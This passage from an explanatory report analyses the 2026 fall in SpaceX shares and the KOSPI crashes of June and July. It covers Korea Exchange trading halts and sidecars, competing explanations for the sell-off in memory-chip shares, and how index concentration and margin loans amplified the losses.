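The shares first fell below $135 in mid-July (Edwards, 2026, *Elon Musk loses trillionaire status as SpaceX stock deflates*). They fell for seven sessions in a row up to 20 July and were at about $110 by the end of the month. Any buying by index funds in those weeks was not enough to hold the price up. Insider sales cannot explain the fall, because the first lock-up did not end until 6 August. Fear of those sales and heavy short selling may both have contributed.

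SpaceX published its first results as a listed company on 4 August. Revenue had risen 92 per cent to $7.81 billion, more than analysts expected, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). The shares rose 9.4 per cent that day in anticipation, then fell 11 per cent. The AI business lost $1.26 billion, and one customer, probably Anthropic, supplied 19.5 per cent of the company's total revenue. The strategist Cory Johnson said in Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) that the IPO had been about "hopes and dreams", "maybe more than any IPO ever".

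The third quarter was much stronger. Revenue reached $14.6 billion and net profit was $4.4 billion, more than double what Wall Street expected (Condon, 2026, *SpaceX turns a profit after a string of losses*). AI revenue nearly tripled in three months to $7.56 billion and overtook Starlink's, largely because SpaceX was leasing computing capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). The shares rose 4.6 per cent in after-hours trading. Two days later, on 22 October, the lock-up on about 1.3 billion shares ended, and the price fell by about 9 per cent.

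SpaceX also spent more, putting $19.6 billion into capital projects in the third quarter, almost as much as in all of 2025, and it forecast $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth. Gerut reports that analysts expect its debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. Investors who took the June bond as a sign of much more spending were right, and Condon lists that spending as a continuing drag on the shares.

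On 4 December the shares closed at $132.01, about 2 per cent below the offer price and 35 per cent below the close of 16 June. They are still expensive. Carter applies the third quarter's profit margin to the company's forecast for early 2027, which implies revenue of about $140 billion a year, and calculates that the market value is almost 85 times the resulting yearly profit after tax.

These events suggest that the shares had simply risen too far in June. The August and October results showed revenue growing faster than analysts had forecast. If the shares had fallen because sellers expected the business to fail, those results should have brought the price back up, but it stayed far below its June peak as more shares became available to trade. The drop on 22 October, straight after excellent results, is the clearest sign of how much a shortage of shares had raised the early price. Worry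 about AI spending is still a good explanation for why the shares fell when they did on 22 June, and perhaps for their slide below $135 in July, before any insider was free to sell.

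## Why was trading in Seoul halted, and what did the halts do?

Trading halted automatically on 23 and 26 June after the KOSPI fell by more than 8 per cent each day. On 23 June the index closed 2.1 per cent below its level at the halt, and on 26 June it closed 2.6 per cent above it. The exchange has halted its main board at least 11 times in 2026, compared with six times in all earlier years. There is no clear sign from those days that a pause either calms selling or makes it worse.

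### The sidecar and the circuit breaker

The sidecar is the milder of the exchange's two rules for sharp falls. It applies to program trading, in which computers send orders for baskets of shares at once. Much of this trading links the share market to index futures, contracts whose value depends on the future level of a share index. When futures on the KOSPI 200, an index of 200 large companies, become cheaper than the shares, traders can profit by buying the futures and selling the shares. Their selling quickly spreads a fall in futures to the share market.

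A sell-side sidecar interrupts that link. If KOSPI 200 futures fall by at least 5 per cent and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program sell orders for five minutes, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). All other trading continues. Buy-side sidecars work the same way after sharp rises. Sidecars have become routine. Money Today (2026) counted 43 sidecars on the main board by 29 July, 23 of them on the sell side.

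A circuit breaker stops everyone from trading. Moves in the KOSPI itself trigger it. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) describes its three levels.

| Level | Fall from the previous close | What the exchange does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 8 per cent | Halts trading for 20 minutes, then holds a 10-minute auction |
| 2 | More than 15 per cent | The same again |
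| 3 | More than 20 per cent | Closes the market for the day |

At each level, the fall must last a minute to trigger a halt. Financial News' *KOSPI and KOSDAQ Trigger Sell Sidecars Together* (2026) reported that the index touched the 8 per cent mark at about 9:56 and 9:59 a.m. on 28 July without a halt. The exchange stopped trading only at about 10:13. According to Oh, of the news site DigitalToday, levels two and three also require the index to be at least 1 per cent below the point where the previous level took effect. This matters mainly when the market opens with a very large loss. If the first halt came with the index already down 15 per cent, the second could not follow until the index had fallen further.

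A halt covers the whole main board and the related futures and options, so even shares that are holding their value stop trading. Shinhan Financial Group, a banking company, ended 23 June 0.2 per cent higher, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Black Tuesday'*, but nobody could trade its shares during that day's halt. The KOSDAQ has its own circuit breaker and stayed open on both days in June. It halted four times between January and the end of July, on 4 March, 8 June, 28 July and 29 July, and the main board also halted on each of those days.

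Samsung Electronics and SK hynix can come close to triggering a halt by themselves. *Black Friday* (Park, 2026) reports that they made up 57.11 per cent of the KOSPI's total value at their peak in late June, which supports the higher of the two estimates given earlier. At that weight, a 14 per cent fall in both shares takes 8 per cent off the index even if no other share moves.

### How a single-price auction reopens the market

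In normal trading, the exchange matches each order as soon as someone is willing to take the other side, so the price can change with every trade. In a single-price auction, it collects orders for a set time, then carries out all the trades at the price at which the most shares can change hands.

Suppose buyers and sellers of one company's shares have placed these orders. Buyers will pay up to their stated price, so more of them are willing to buy at lower prices. Sellers will accept their stated price or more.

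| Price | Shares buyers would take | Shares sellers would offer | Shares that could trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2,000 | 100 |
| 98 | 300 | 1,400 | 300 |
| 96 | 600 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 94 | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| 92 | 1,500 | 500 | 500 |

The auction price is 94 because 800 shares can trade there, more than at any other price. A buyer who offered 100 pays 94, and a seller who would have accepted 92 receives 94. Orders to buy another 200 shares at 94 are not filled.

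In normal trading, someone who had to sell 800 shares at once to the same buyers would sell 100 at 100, 200 at 98, 300 at 96 and the last 200 at 94. Other traders would see the price fall by 6 per cent in a moment, and some might sell in response. An auction gives more buyers time to arrive before the price is set, and it removes the advantage of being fastest. But if most of the orders are still to sell, the auction price will be low.

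Kim explains in *KOSPI Triggers Third Circuit Breaker of the Year* that continuous trading resumes after the auction. A level-one circuit breaker therefore interrupts normal trading for 30 minutes in total.

### 23 June by the clock

The KOSPI began to slide steadily at around 9:20 a.m. The exchange imposed a sidecar, which suspended program selling for about five minutes, at 11:40:44, when KOSPI 200 futures were down 5.12 per cent, according to Korea Economic Daily's *Kospi Suffers ‘Black Tuesday,’ Plunges 9.99%*. The index kept falling and was down 7.44 per cent at 2:20 p.m.

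The circuit breaker halted trading at 2:33:43 p.m., when the index was at 8,378.25, down 8.07 per cent. According to the rule's timetable, the auction began at about 2:54 and continuous trading resumed at about 3:04, 26 minutes before the close. The index had lost another 174 points by the close.

Reports of two circuit breakers that day count the sidecar as one of them. Financial News' *KOSPI turns pale"... Sell-side circuit breaker triggered* (2026), for instance, calls the 11:40 measure a "sell-side circuit breaker", although it correctly describes the measure as a suspension of program sell orders. There was only one halt that day, because Korea Economic Daily counts it as the fourth of the year and the tenth ever, and the halt on 26 June was the fifth and the eleventh.

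### 26 June by the clock

The market fell faster on Friday. Kim and Park report that the sidecar began at 11:12:12 a.m., while Financial News reports 11:18. The more precise time is more likely to be right, and the later one is close to when the five-minute suspension ended. By Park's figures, program trades accounted for 3.9 trillion won of net selling that day, so a five-minute pause could delay only a small part of it.

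The circuit breaker came at 12:10:12 p.m., 58 minutes after the sidecar, with the index down 8.19 per cent. The auction would have run from about 12:30 to 12:40. At 1:14 the KOSPI was down 7.30 per cent, but by 1:50 it was down 8.37 per cent. The exchange did not stop trading again, because each level of the circuit breaker applies only once a day. The day's low had come by 1:45, probably after the market reopened. The index then recovered over the rest of the afternoon.

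On 26 June, buyers had about 2 hours and 50 minutes to respond between the auction and the end of the session, more than six times as long as on Tuesday 23 June.

### Every main-board halt of 2026

The table lists the halts up to late November, all at level one, with the reasons press reports gave at the time.

| Date | Time of halt | Main reasons reported | KOSPI at the close | Change on the day, per cent |
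|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | about 11:20 a.m. | War between the United States and Iran | about 5,090 | −12.06 |
| 9 March | 10:31 a.m. | Jump in oil prices | 5,251.87 | −5.96 |
| 8 June | 9:03 a.m. | Fear of higher US interest rates, fall in chip shares | 7,484.41 | −8.29 |
| 23 June | 2:33 p.m. | Fall in US technology shares | 8,203.84 | −9.99 |
| 26 June | 12:10 p.m. | Fear that high memory prices would reduce demand | 8,411.21 | −5.81 |
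| 7 July | 1:51 p.m. | Doubts that AI-driven profits would last | about 7,660 | −4.9 |
| 13 July | 1:28 p.m. | Profit-taking in SK hynix, new US and Iranian strikes | 6,871.20 at the halt | −8.08 at the halt |
| 28 July | 10:13 a.m. | Chinese progress in chips, cost of AI spending | 6,023.66 | −10.84 |
| 29 July | 12:32 p.m. | Disappointing SK hynix results | 5,663.24 | −5.98 |
| 15 October | by 12:50 p.m. | Doubts about AI, US inflation | 5,554.22 | −7.5 |
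| 6 November | 9:03 a.m. | Fear of US limits on AI data centres | 5,059.69 | −6.02 |

The 12.06 per cent fall on 4 March is the largest in the KOSPI's history. Both halts in March followed news about the war and oil, and most of the later ones were related to chips or AI.

Reports give different causes for the KOSPI's fall on 13 July. An analyst quoted in Financial News' *KOSPI triggers circuit breaker after sharp sell-off in electronics and chip stocks* (2026) pointed to profit-taking after SK hynix listed its shares in the United States, and to worries about its coming results. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) attributed the fall to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The first explanation fits the losses better, because SK hynix fell 15.37 per cent that day, by Edaily's figures, while chemical and textile shares were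 slightly up in the early afternoon.

The four halts in July were a record for one month, according to Fortune (2026). Park (2026) reports in *Unprecedented Market Panic, 'Circuit Breakers' Triggered for Two Consecutive Days* that the halts on 28 and 29 July were the first on consecutive days. Hunter, Wee and Lee wrote for Reuters in *South Korea $2 trillion stock rout breaks records* that the index was down as much as 12.6 per cent on the second day, but it recovered more than half of that loss by the close.

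On 6 November the exchange used both rules, in the reverse of the usual order. The KOSPI fell more than 8 per cent within about three minutes of the opening, and the exchange halted all trading for 20 minutes from 9:03 a.m. The sidecar came at 9:34, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026). By the rule's timetable, continuous trading had resumed one minute earlier, and futures must stay down 5 per cent for one minute to trigger a sidecar. Some of the confusion about that day comes from an early report, Park's *AI investment fears spark panic selling in Samsung, SK hynix* (2026), which wrongly said that a circuit breaker suspends program trading for five minutes, as a sidecar does.

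The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) called the halt on 6 November the tenth of 2026, but it is the eleventh on the dated list, and the seventeenth ever. The error began in July, when the newspaper, using reports from the Yonhap news agency, numbered the halt on 13 July the seventh and the one on 29 July the eighth, leaving out the halt on 28 July.

Later in November the exchange imposed sidecars on the 20th, 23rd and 25th. The index was down 5.54 per cent late in the morning of the 25th, according to The Korea Times' *Seoul shares down over 5% late Wednesday morning on tech rout* (2026). That was well short of the fall that triggers a halt.

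### Do trading halts help?

The case for halts is that prices in a panic can fall further than the news justifies. Potential buyers cannot tell whether sellers know something bad or need to raise cash, so they wait, and each sale lowers the price more. A pause gives buyers time to check the news and place orders. It also gives investors who bought with margin loans time to find money before their brokers sell their shares.

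The main objection to halts is that they can cause the selling they are meant to prevent. A trader who wants to sell and sees the index down 7.5 per cent knows that trading may soon stop. A trader who waits may be unable to sell for half an hour while the news gets worse, so selling at once is safer. If many traders do this, they push the index to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and colleagues, 2024) models a market with such a rule mathematically. In the model, the rule lowered the share price and made it more volatile, and a halt became more likely as the price neared the threshold.

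China's experience in January 2016 is the best-known example. Its new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes when an index of large companies moved 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. On 4 January, the first day of the rule, the index fell 5 per cent and trading paused. Within minutes of the market reopening, the fall reached 7 per cent. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after it opened. Regulators then suspended the rule, which had been in force for four trading days. Investors also had other reasons to sell that week, including weak economic data and a falling currency, so the rule did not cause all of the fall.

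The Korean rule gives sellers less reason to hurry than China's did. After the first halt in China, a further fall of only 2 percentage points closed the market for the day, so anyone who still wanted to sell had to be quick. In Korea, 7 points separate the first halt from the second, and the market closes early only after a 20 per cent fall.

There is some sign of a magnet effect on 23 June. After the sidecar, the market took 2 hours and 40 minutes to fall a little over 2 percentage points, then lost the last 0.63 points before the halt in 14 minutes, about three times as fast. But the selling was faster still after trading resumed, when the next threshold was too far away for fear of another halt to explain it. Leveraged funds, which have to trade heavily near the close, are a more likely cause. The trading on 28 July also fits poorly with a magnet effect, because the index touched the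 threshold twice and moved away from it before the halt came.

The KOSPI finished the day above its level at the halt on seven of the ten days in the table with a known close, though only slightly on 8 June. It finished lower on 4 March, 23 June and 28 July, the days of the three largest one-day falls in the table. This is weak evidence that the halts calmed the market, because seven or more higher finishes out of ten would happen by chance about one time in six if rises and falls after a halt were equally likely.

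The KOSPI rose on the next trading day after nine of the first 12 halts, according to Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026), including a gain of 9.6 per cent after the crash of 4 March. But it fell another 5.4 per cent on the day after the halt of 7 July, and the halt of 28 July was followed by another the next day. The halts may not have caused the gains, since shares often rebound from steep falls without one. The index rose more than 6 per cent on 24 November, for example, a day after a fall that had triggered only a sidecar.

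A fair test would compare halts with similar falls during which trading continued. *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (Lee, Ready and Seguin, 1994) did this for halts in single American shares, matching each halt with a period when the share price moved about as much without one. On the first full trading day afterwards, volume was 230 per cent higher and volatility 50 to 115 per cent higher after the halts than after the matched periods. These results count against the idea that a pause calms trading, but they may not apply to a whole market. An exchange often halts a single share because the company has important news, which would itself lead to more trading.

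The two halts in June differed in too many ways for such a comparison. One came late in a day of steady selling and the other at midday, after two days of strong gains, and nobody knows where the index would have closed without them. But the halt on 23 June did not stop the fall, and the one on 26 June did not prevent a recovery, so halts do not always do either.

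## What set off the selling of memory-chip shares?

The falls of early June fit well with a disappointing sales forecast from the chip designer Broadcom and a strong American jobs report that made interest-rate rises more likely. The falls of 23 and 26 June are harder to explain, because investors already knew most of the news that commentators blamed and had kept buying chip shares despite it. Only a report about SK hynix's production plans appeared at the right time on 23 June, and the trade press had published much of its content in April.

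### Broadcom and the jobs report

Broadcom designs custom AI processors and the networking chips that connect them. On 3 June, it reported quarterly AI-chip sales of $10.8 billion, up 143 per cent on the year and above its own forecast (Broadcom, 2026). It predicted $16.0 billion for the next quarter, more than three times the figure of a year earlier. Investors had hoped for more, and Broadcom's shares fell more than 12 per cent the next day, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily.

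The KOSPI then lost 5.54 per cent on Friday 5 June, in the first Korean session after Broadcom's fall. The American jobs report cannot have contributed, because it came out hours after the Seoul market closed. It showed that employers had added 172,000 jobs in May, nearly double the forecasts, according to *Tech stocks lead market bloodbath* (Ma, 2026). A strong labour market gives the Federal Reserve less reason to cut interest rates and more reason to raise them. The Nasdaq Composite fell 4 per cent that Friday, its worst day since April 2025.

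Monday 8 June was Korean investors' first chance to react to the jobs report. The exchange halted trading three minutes after the opening, as one would expect if bad news had built up over the weekend, and the KOSPI closed down 8.29 per cent. *KOSPI plunges 8% on concerns over end of chip earnings cycle* (Jun, 2026) cites fears about interest rates and worries, following Broadcom's results, that chip profits had peaked.

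The rise in interest rates explains only part of the selling. A profit due in n years is worth profit ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ today, where r is the interest rate. The yield on ten-year US government debt rose by 0.055 percentage points on 5 June, to 4.532 per cent. That rise reduces the present value of a profit due in ten years by about 0.5 per cent, and of one due in thirty years by about 1.6 per cent. Discounting alone cannot explain a 4 per cent fall in the Nasdaq, let alone an 8 per cent fall in an index full of companies already making record profits. Investors may also have feared that more expensive credit would slow the building of data centres.

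American investors soon changed their minds. By midday in New York on 8 June, only hours after Seoul's crash had ended, Micron and Broadcom were up about 6.5 per cent, according to *The AI trade's worst day in a year became a buying opportunity* (Roytburg, 2026).

### What investors already knew on 23 June

The previous night's losses in New York don't explain the selling on 23 June well, though many accounts begin with them. Korean investors knew about those losses at 9 a.m., and the KOSPI still opened almost level. The losses also didn't include the memory makers Micron and Sandisk, which had closed at record highs, as Asianet Newsable's *MU, SNDK, DRAM Fall Sharply From Record Highs* notes.

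Micron's shares did fall by more than 4 per cent at one point in after-hours trading, according to 박 (2026), in *역대 최대 낙폭 기록한 韓증시…'검은 화요일' 대폭락 왜?*. This is a more plausible trigger, since investors were nervous about the quarterly results Micron was due to report on Wednesday. However, the main after-hours session in New York ends just as Seoul opens, so any fall in that session should have affected Korean opening prices too.

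Doubts about debt-funded AI spending have a similar problem as an explanation. *KOSPI plunges 9.9% on foreign and institutional selling* (Bae and Lim, 2026) reports that investors questioned the returns on AI as companies raised large amounts of capital. News of the SpaceX bond, the main example, had reached Seoul before the opening on Friday 19 June, yet the KOSPI set records that day and on Monday. Borrowing by AI companies also helps memory makers at first, because some of the money is spent on memory, but it harms them if investors stop financing the spending. SpaceX's 16 per cent fall on Monday may have looked like an early sign of that, but Korean investors also knew about it by the next opening in Seoul.

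Analysts disagreed about the role of interest rates. In Financial News' *Is the semiconductor boom over?* (2026), Lee Sang-heon of iM Securities blamed a stronger dollar and rising bond yields for worries about technology spending. Han Ji-young of Kiwoom Securities told Jun that oil prices, the ten-year US yield and the dollar had barely changed, so it was hard to attribute the selling to the wider economy. The won moved by only 0.14 per cent against the dollar that day. Lee was describing recent weeks and Han a single day, so both could be right about the facts, but Han's point is more relevant to what set off the selling.

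Market moves on two other days are also evidence against interest rates as the trigger. On 17 June, Federal Reserve officials left rates unchanged but published forecasts that pointed to higher ones. The next day, the KOSPI rose 2.25 per cent and closed above 9,000 for the first time, according to The Star's *South Korea's KOSPI index tops 9,000 as chipmakers hit records* (2026). On 25 June, new figures put US inflation at 4.1 per cent, the highest since April 2023, according to Benzinga's *Micron Rallies 15%, Apple Sinks 6% On Memory Costs* (2026). The figure matched forecasts, and Micron's shares rose sharply that day.

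박 adds two Korean causes. The index company MSCI had again declined to move South Korea towards developed-market status, and politicians were discussing a tax on unrealised gains. Either could have hurt all Korean shares, which would help explain why the selling spread beyond the chip makers. But these causes don't explain Micron's fall in New York, unless American investors were following Seoul.

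### The report about SK hynix

On the morning of 23 June, the Korean business site Chosun Biz reported that SK hynix was delaying the conversion of some production lines to HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, and would use the capacity for ordinary DRAM instead. Awesome Capital's *Korean Article That Sent Memory Stocks Tumbling And Sparked A Global Selloff* (2026), a repost from the financial site ZeroHedge, includes a translation of the report. ZeroHedge highlighted the report at about the time the Seoul market opened, and the KOSPI began its steady slide at around 9:20 a.m. The report's timing therefore fits the fall better than that of any other proposed trigger.

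Investors could read the report as good or bad news, and comments from an unnamed official familiar with SK hynix supported both readings. The official said that Samsung was making large profits from ordinary DRAM and that production forecasts for Rubin, the Nvidia processor that uses HBM4, were falling.

The pessimistic interpretation is that if Nvidia makes fewer Rubin processors, it needs less HBM, and perhaps its customers want less computing power. Joaquim (2026), in *Chip Stocks Hold Selloff*, took the change as a sign that demand for computing could slow.

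The favorable interpretation is based on profit. HBM still sold for more per gigabit, but it costs more to make because manufacturers must stack the chips, package them and control their heat. Chosun Biz put the operating margin on ordinary DRAM more than 15 percentage points above that on HBM. A company with limited factory space would therefore earn more by making ordinary DRAM, even if demand for AI processors stayed strong.

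Shipment forecasts support the optimistic interpretation, at least for the industry as a whole. TrendForce's *Memory Giants Split on HBM4 Strategy* (2026) reports that the research firm cut its 2026 forecast for SK hynix's HBM4 shipments from 4.5 billion to 4 billion gigabits but raised Samsung's from 3.5 billion to 4 billion, leaving the total for the two companies at 8 billion. If customers had wanted less HBM4 overall, Samsung's forecast should not have risen.

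TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) gives another reason for the cut: SK hynix's HBM4 was late in passing customers' tests. That would help Samsung, SK hynix's main rival, but Samsung's shares fell almost exactly as far as SK hynix's, so investors were not distinguishing between the two.

Much of the information in the report was also old. In April, TrendForce's *HBM4 Strategies Diverge* (2026) covered a Korean press report that SK hynix would cut HBM4 shipments by 20 to 30 per cent because Rubin was late. TrendForce lowered its forecast for Rubin's share of Nvidia's high-end processor shipments in 2026 from 29 to 22 per cent, and raised its forecast for the older Blackwell's share from 61 to 71 per cent. Blackwell uses the previous generation of HBM, so a delay to Rubin did not necessarily mean fewer AI processors. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, had said in March that other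 memory was more profitable than HBM.

The KOSPI rose more than 60 per cent between early April and early June, led by Samsung and SK hynix, so this news had not stopped investors from buying. Old news can still move prices if many traders first notice it on the same morning. The report probably prompted some selling, but it does not explain the afternoon's fall well. The index was down 487 points at 12:53 p.m., according to figures in Asia Business Daily's *KOSPI and KOSDAQ Plunge, Trigger Intraday Sell-Side Sidecar Before Rebounding*, and lost another 423 before the close. None of the accounts identifies fresh news in those hours.

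### Profit-taking before Micron's results

Han attributed the selling to foreign investors taking profits after too much money had gone into chip shares. SK hynix had risen for eight sessions in a row. In a note cited in Nguyen's *Micron and Sandisk lead a sharp tech selloff in a 'gut-check' moment*, Daniel O'Regan of the bank Mizuho pointed out that US chip shares had doubled in less than six months.

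After a rise like that, almost anyone who sells is taking a profit, so profit-taking is nearly always a true explanation. It explains why many holders were willing to sell, but not why they sold when they did, since they had similar profits the day before. By 5 June, foreign investors had also been selling Korean shares for 20 sessions in a row, and the KOSPI had reached a new high during that run.

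Micron's upcoming results may explain the timing of the selling. Seo Sang-young of Mirae Asset Securities told 박 that investors expected selling unless Micron beat forecasts by a wide margin, and that this worry was already affecting prices. The rebound after the results fits his account. The fall most plausibly began with investors selling ahead of those results, prompted by the SK hynix report, although no data on individual sellers' motives confirm this.

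### How a higher price can raise or lower revenue

Micron (2026) reported a net profit of $28.2 billion for March to May. Its revenue of $41.5 billion exceeded the $35.9 billion that Wall Street expected, according to Constellation Research's *Micron's Q3 surges, outlook raised for Q4* (2026). Micron forecast revenue of about $50 billion for the next quarter. It also expected supplies to remain tight beyond 2027, according to Quartr's *Micron Technology (MU) Q3 2026 earnings summary*.

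Higher prices produced most of Micron's growth. Its revenue rose by $17.6 billion, or 74 per cent, in one quarter, while its cost of goods sold rose by only $0.3 billion, or 5 per cent. Nellis and Soni reported in *Apple raises prices of MacBooks, iPads as memory costs skyrocket* that DRAM contract prices had risen by as much as 98 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, and that TrendForce expected them to rise another 58 to 63 per cent in the second. At the top of those ranges, prices would have more than tripled in six months.

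Whether a price rise increases revenue depends on how much buyers cut back. Suppose a company sells 100 chips at $10 each, then raises the price to $15.

| Price | Chips sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100 | $1,000 |
| $15 | 100 | $1,500 |
| $15 | 80 | $1,200 |
| $15 | 67 | about $1,000 |
| $15 | 50 | $750 |

The company gains until buyers cut their purchases by a third. More generally, if the price rises by a fraction g, revenue falls only when sales volume drops by more than g ÷ (1 + g). If the price triples, g is 2 and the threshold is two thirds.

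Memory makers were a long way from that threshold in June. The research firm IDC expected smartphone sales to fall by nearly 14 per cent in 2026 and PC sales by 11.3 per cent. Micron's phone and PC division brought in 28 per cent of the company's revenue, so a 14 per cent drop in the division's volume would cost Micron about 4 per cent of revenue at unchanged prices. Micron could meet at most two thirds of demand, so customers could also cancel up to a third of their orders before it had chips left over, unless they had inflated those orders in the hope of a larger share.

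The greater danger was a fall in chip prices. Prices were high because buyers were competing for scarce chips, and they could drop once that competition eased, even if chipmakers still sold everything they made. Since lower prices do not reduce costs, the whole loss would come out of profit. A 30 per cent price cut at the same volume would take $12.4 billion off Micron's quarterly revenue and reduce its operating profit by 37 per cent, from $33.3 billion to $20.9 billion. A small change in expected demand can therefore justify a large change in the share price.

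Long-term contracts reduce this risk. Micron had 16 of them, up from one a year earlier, according to Lee and Im, and customers had committed $22 billion.

### Apple's price rises

Nusca (2026) reports that Apple raised Mac prices by 15 to 20 per cent and iPad prices by 15 to 25 per cent on Thursday 25 June. Its cheapest laptop, the MacBook Neo, went from $599 to $699, and the basic iPad Air from $599 to $749. Apple did not change the price of the iPhone, which generates half of the company's revenue. The same day, Microsoft announced that its Xbox games consoles would cost $100 to $150 more from August. Xbox (2026), Microsoft's games business, said that the prices it pays for memory and storage had risen more than 2.5-fold and that it expected them to double again by autumn 2027.

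On Thursday, investors in Seoul expected the memory shortage to keep profits high for years, but on Friday they worried that expensive memory would lead people to buy fewer devices, and device makers to buy fewer chips. Both views can be right, because a price rise that helps a chip maker this quarter can eventually drive its customers away. Han told Kim that investors also feared that the large data-centre companies would cut their spending, but called worries about falling memory demand "excessive".

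The timing again counts against a simple explanation. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had already called price rises "unavoidable" in a *Wall Street Journal* interview, according to Reuters' *Apple to raise prices due to memory chip shortage* (2026). Business Recorder's market report of 18 June included both this news and an all-time high for SK hynix shares. A week later, only the size and date of the increases were new.

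American investors learned those details on Thursday and still pushed Micron's shares sharply higher. Korean investors knew about both Apple's prices and Micron's results when the KOSPI opened on Friday, yet the index opened only a little lower. Financial News called Apple's move the immediate trigger for the crash but wrote that Apple was still considering the price increases, which had taken effect the day before.

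Profit-taking explains Friday's selling at least as well, given SK hynix's jump the day before. Brokers were still confident in the chip makers. KB Securities had raised its target price for Samsung on Thursday, and Mirae Asset had raised its target for SK hynix from 3.8 million to 4.2 million won, according to Kim (2026), in *Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix shares slide 3-4% after previous day's surge*.

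The worry about expensive memory lasted beyond that week. In late July, Financial News (2026) reported that investors still feared customers would cut purchases and also expected new factories to create a surplus. Samsung and SK hynix were planning to double their DRAM capacity.

### How much of the fall can news explain?

Reporters have to explain a market's move within hours, and they already know its direction when they choose the cause. On most days there is enough good and bad news to explain either a rise or a fall. If Korean chip shares had risen on 23 June, reporters could just as easily have cited the SK hynix report as evidence of high profit margins on ordinary DRAM. Nguyen quotes Jeffrey Favuzza, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, who saw no "singular answer" for that day's selling. Favuzza also listed Chinese open-source AI models and AI users' efforts to use less computing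 as possible worries.

The size of the fall is harder to explain than its direction. SK hynix lost an eighth of its market value on Tuesday and had regained it by Thursday. Micron's results were a good reason to buy, but nothing published on Tuesday suggested that SK hynix's future profits had shrunk by an eighth. News that was available everywhere also cannot explain why the KOSPI fell so much further that day than the Nasdaq Composite. The weight of two chip companies in the Korean index accounts for part of the difference, but many other Korean shares fell steeply too. Borrowed money and leveraged funds in Korea are a more likely explanation for the rest, because they can force investors to sell regardless of what they think of the news.

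## Why did Korean shares fall further than others?

On 23 June the KOSPI fell 9.99 per cent and the Nasdaq Composite 2.2 per cent, although Samsung Electronics and SK hynix lost slightly less than their American rivals Micron and Sandisk. Most of the gap between the indices comes from the two Korean chip makers' large weight in the KOSPI, and the rest from steep falls in other Korean shares. Funds designed to return twice the daily move in Samsung or SK hynix shares probably made the index's fall worse, by a rough estimate of just over one percentage point. Margin loans probably added little that day.

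### Two companies in one index

Samsung and SK hynix make up about half of the KOSPI, according to *Preying on Leveraged ETFs*, a Princeton University study (Zhao, 2026). At that weight, their 12.4 per cent fall took 6.2 percentage points off the index, nearly two thirds of its total fall. At the higher weight given earlier, it took off about 7 percentage points.

The Nasdaq would also have fallen steeply if it were as concentrated as the KOSPI. If Micron, which lost 13.2 per cent, had made up half of the index and the other half had fallen by 2 per cent, the index would have lost 7.6 per cent. Concentration therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the gap between the falls in New York and Seoul.

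The other third comes from the rest of the Korean market, which fell by about 7 per cent on average. Index trading explains some of this, because arbitrage between KOSPI 200 futures and shares spreads selling to every company in that index, including carmakers and banks. It explains the steep fall in the KOSDAQ less well, because KOSDAQ companies are not in the KOSPI 200. Investors with losses on chip shares may have sold other holdings to raise cash, but the trading data do not show why they sold.

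Some funds also have to sell part of a holding when it becomes too large a proportion of the fund. An ordinary Korean exchange-traded fund must own at least ten stocks and keep each below 30 per cent, according to Kiwoom Securities' *국내 단일종목 레버리지 ETF 출시 본격화*. If SK hynix makes up just under 30 per cent of a fund and rises by 20 per cent while the other stocks don't change, it grows to about 34 per cent and the fund has to sell some of it.

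Limits like this cause selling after a share outperforms the others. On 23 June the two chip shares underperformed the rest of the market, so their weights shrank and the limits created less pressure to sell. The limits may explain some of the selling during the rally, but not the crash. Financial News (2026) reported that the National Pension Service, Korea's state pension fund, was expected to adjust its shareholdings only from July.

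### Who sold and who bought

Foreign investors and Korean institutions sold on 23 June, while individuals bought. Jun's totals cover both the Korea Exchange and Nextrade, a separate venue where the same shares trade. Financial News' *It's Exactly Like the Peak of the Dot-Com Bubble* (2026) gives the exchange's own figures, which are smaller.

| Net purchases on 23 June, trillion won | Korea Exchange only | Including Nextrade |
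|---|---|---|
| Foreign investors | −4.12 | −5.79 |
| Institutions | −4.55 | about −5.3 |
| Individuals | +8.58 | +11.11 |

The institutions' figure in the last column is what remains after counting the other two, so it includes small trades by other companies. The individuals' 11.11 trillion won, about $7.2 billion, was a one-day record.

These figures show that individuals bought the shares that others sold, but took a record amount only at much lower prices. The figures do not measure selling pressure, because every sale has a buyer.

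Foreign selling alone is also a weak explanation, because foreigners had been selling throughout the rally. On 22 June they owned 47.52 per cent of Samsung, the lowest level since August 2013, according to Financial News. SBS Star's *Foreign Investors Sell Off Samsung and SK Hynix* describes their sales up to mid-June as trimming after sharp gains.

### Margin loans and forced sales

A margin loan can turn a fall in prices into more selling, because the lender protects itself by selling the borrower's shares. Suppose an investor with 4 million won borrows 6 million from a broker and buys shares worth 10 million. The broker requires the shares to be worth at least 140 per cent of the loan, or 8.4 million won. If their value falls below that, the broker demands more money (a margin call). If the investor does not pay, the broker sells enough shares to bring the ratio back to 140 per cent.

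| Fall in share price, per cent | Value of shares, million won | Investor's own money | Shares as a percentage of loan | Forced sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 4.00 | 167 | none |
| 12.5 | 8.75 | 2.75 | 146 | none |
| 16 | 8.40 | 2.40 | 140 | none |
| 20 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 133 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 7.50 | 1.50 | 125 | 2.25 |

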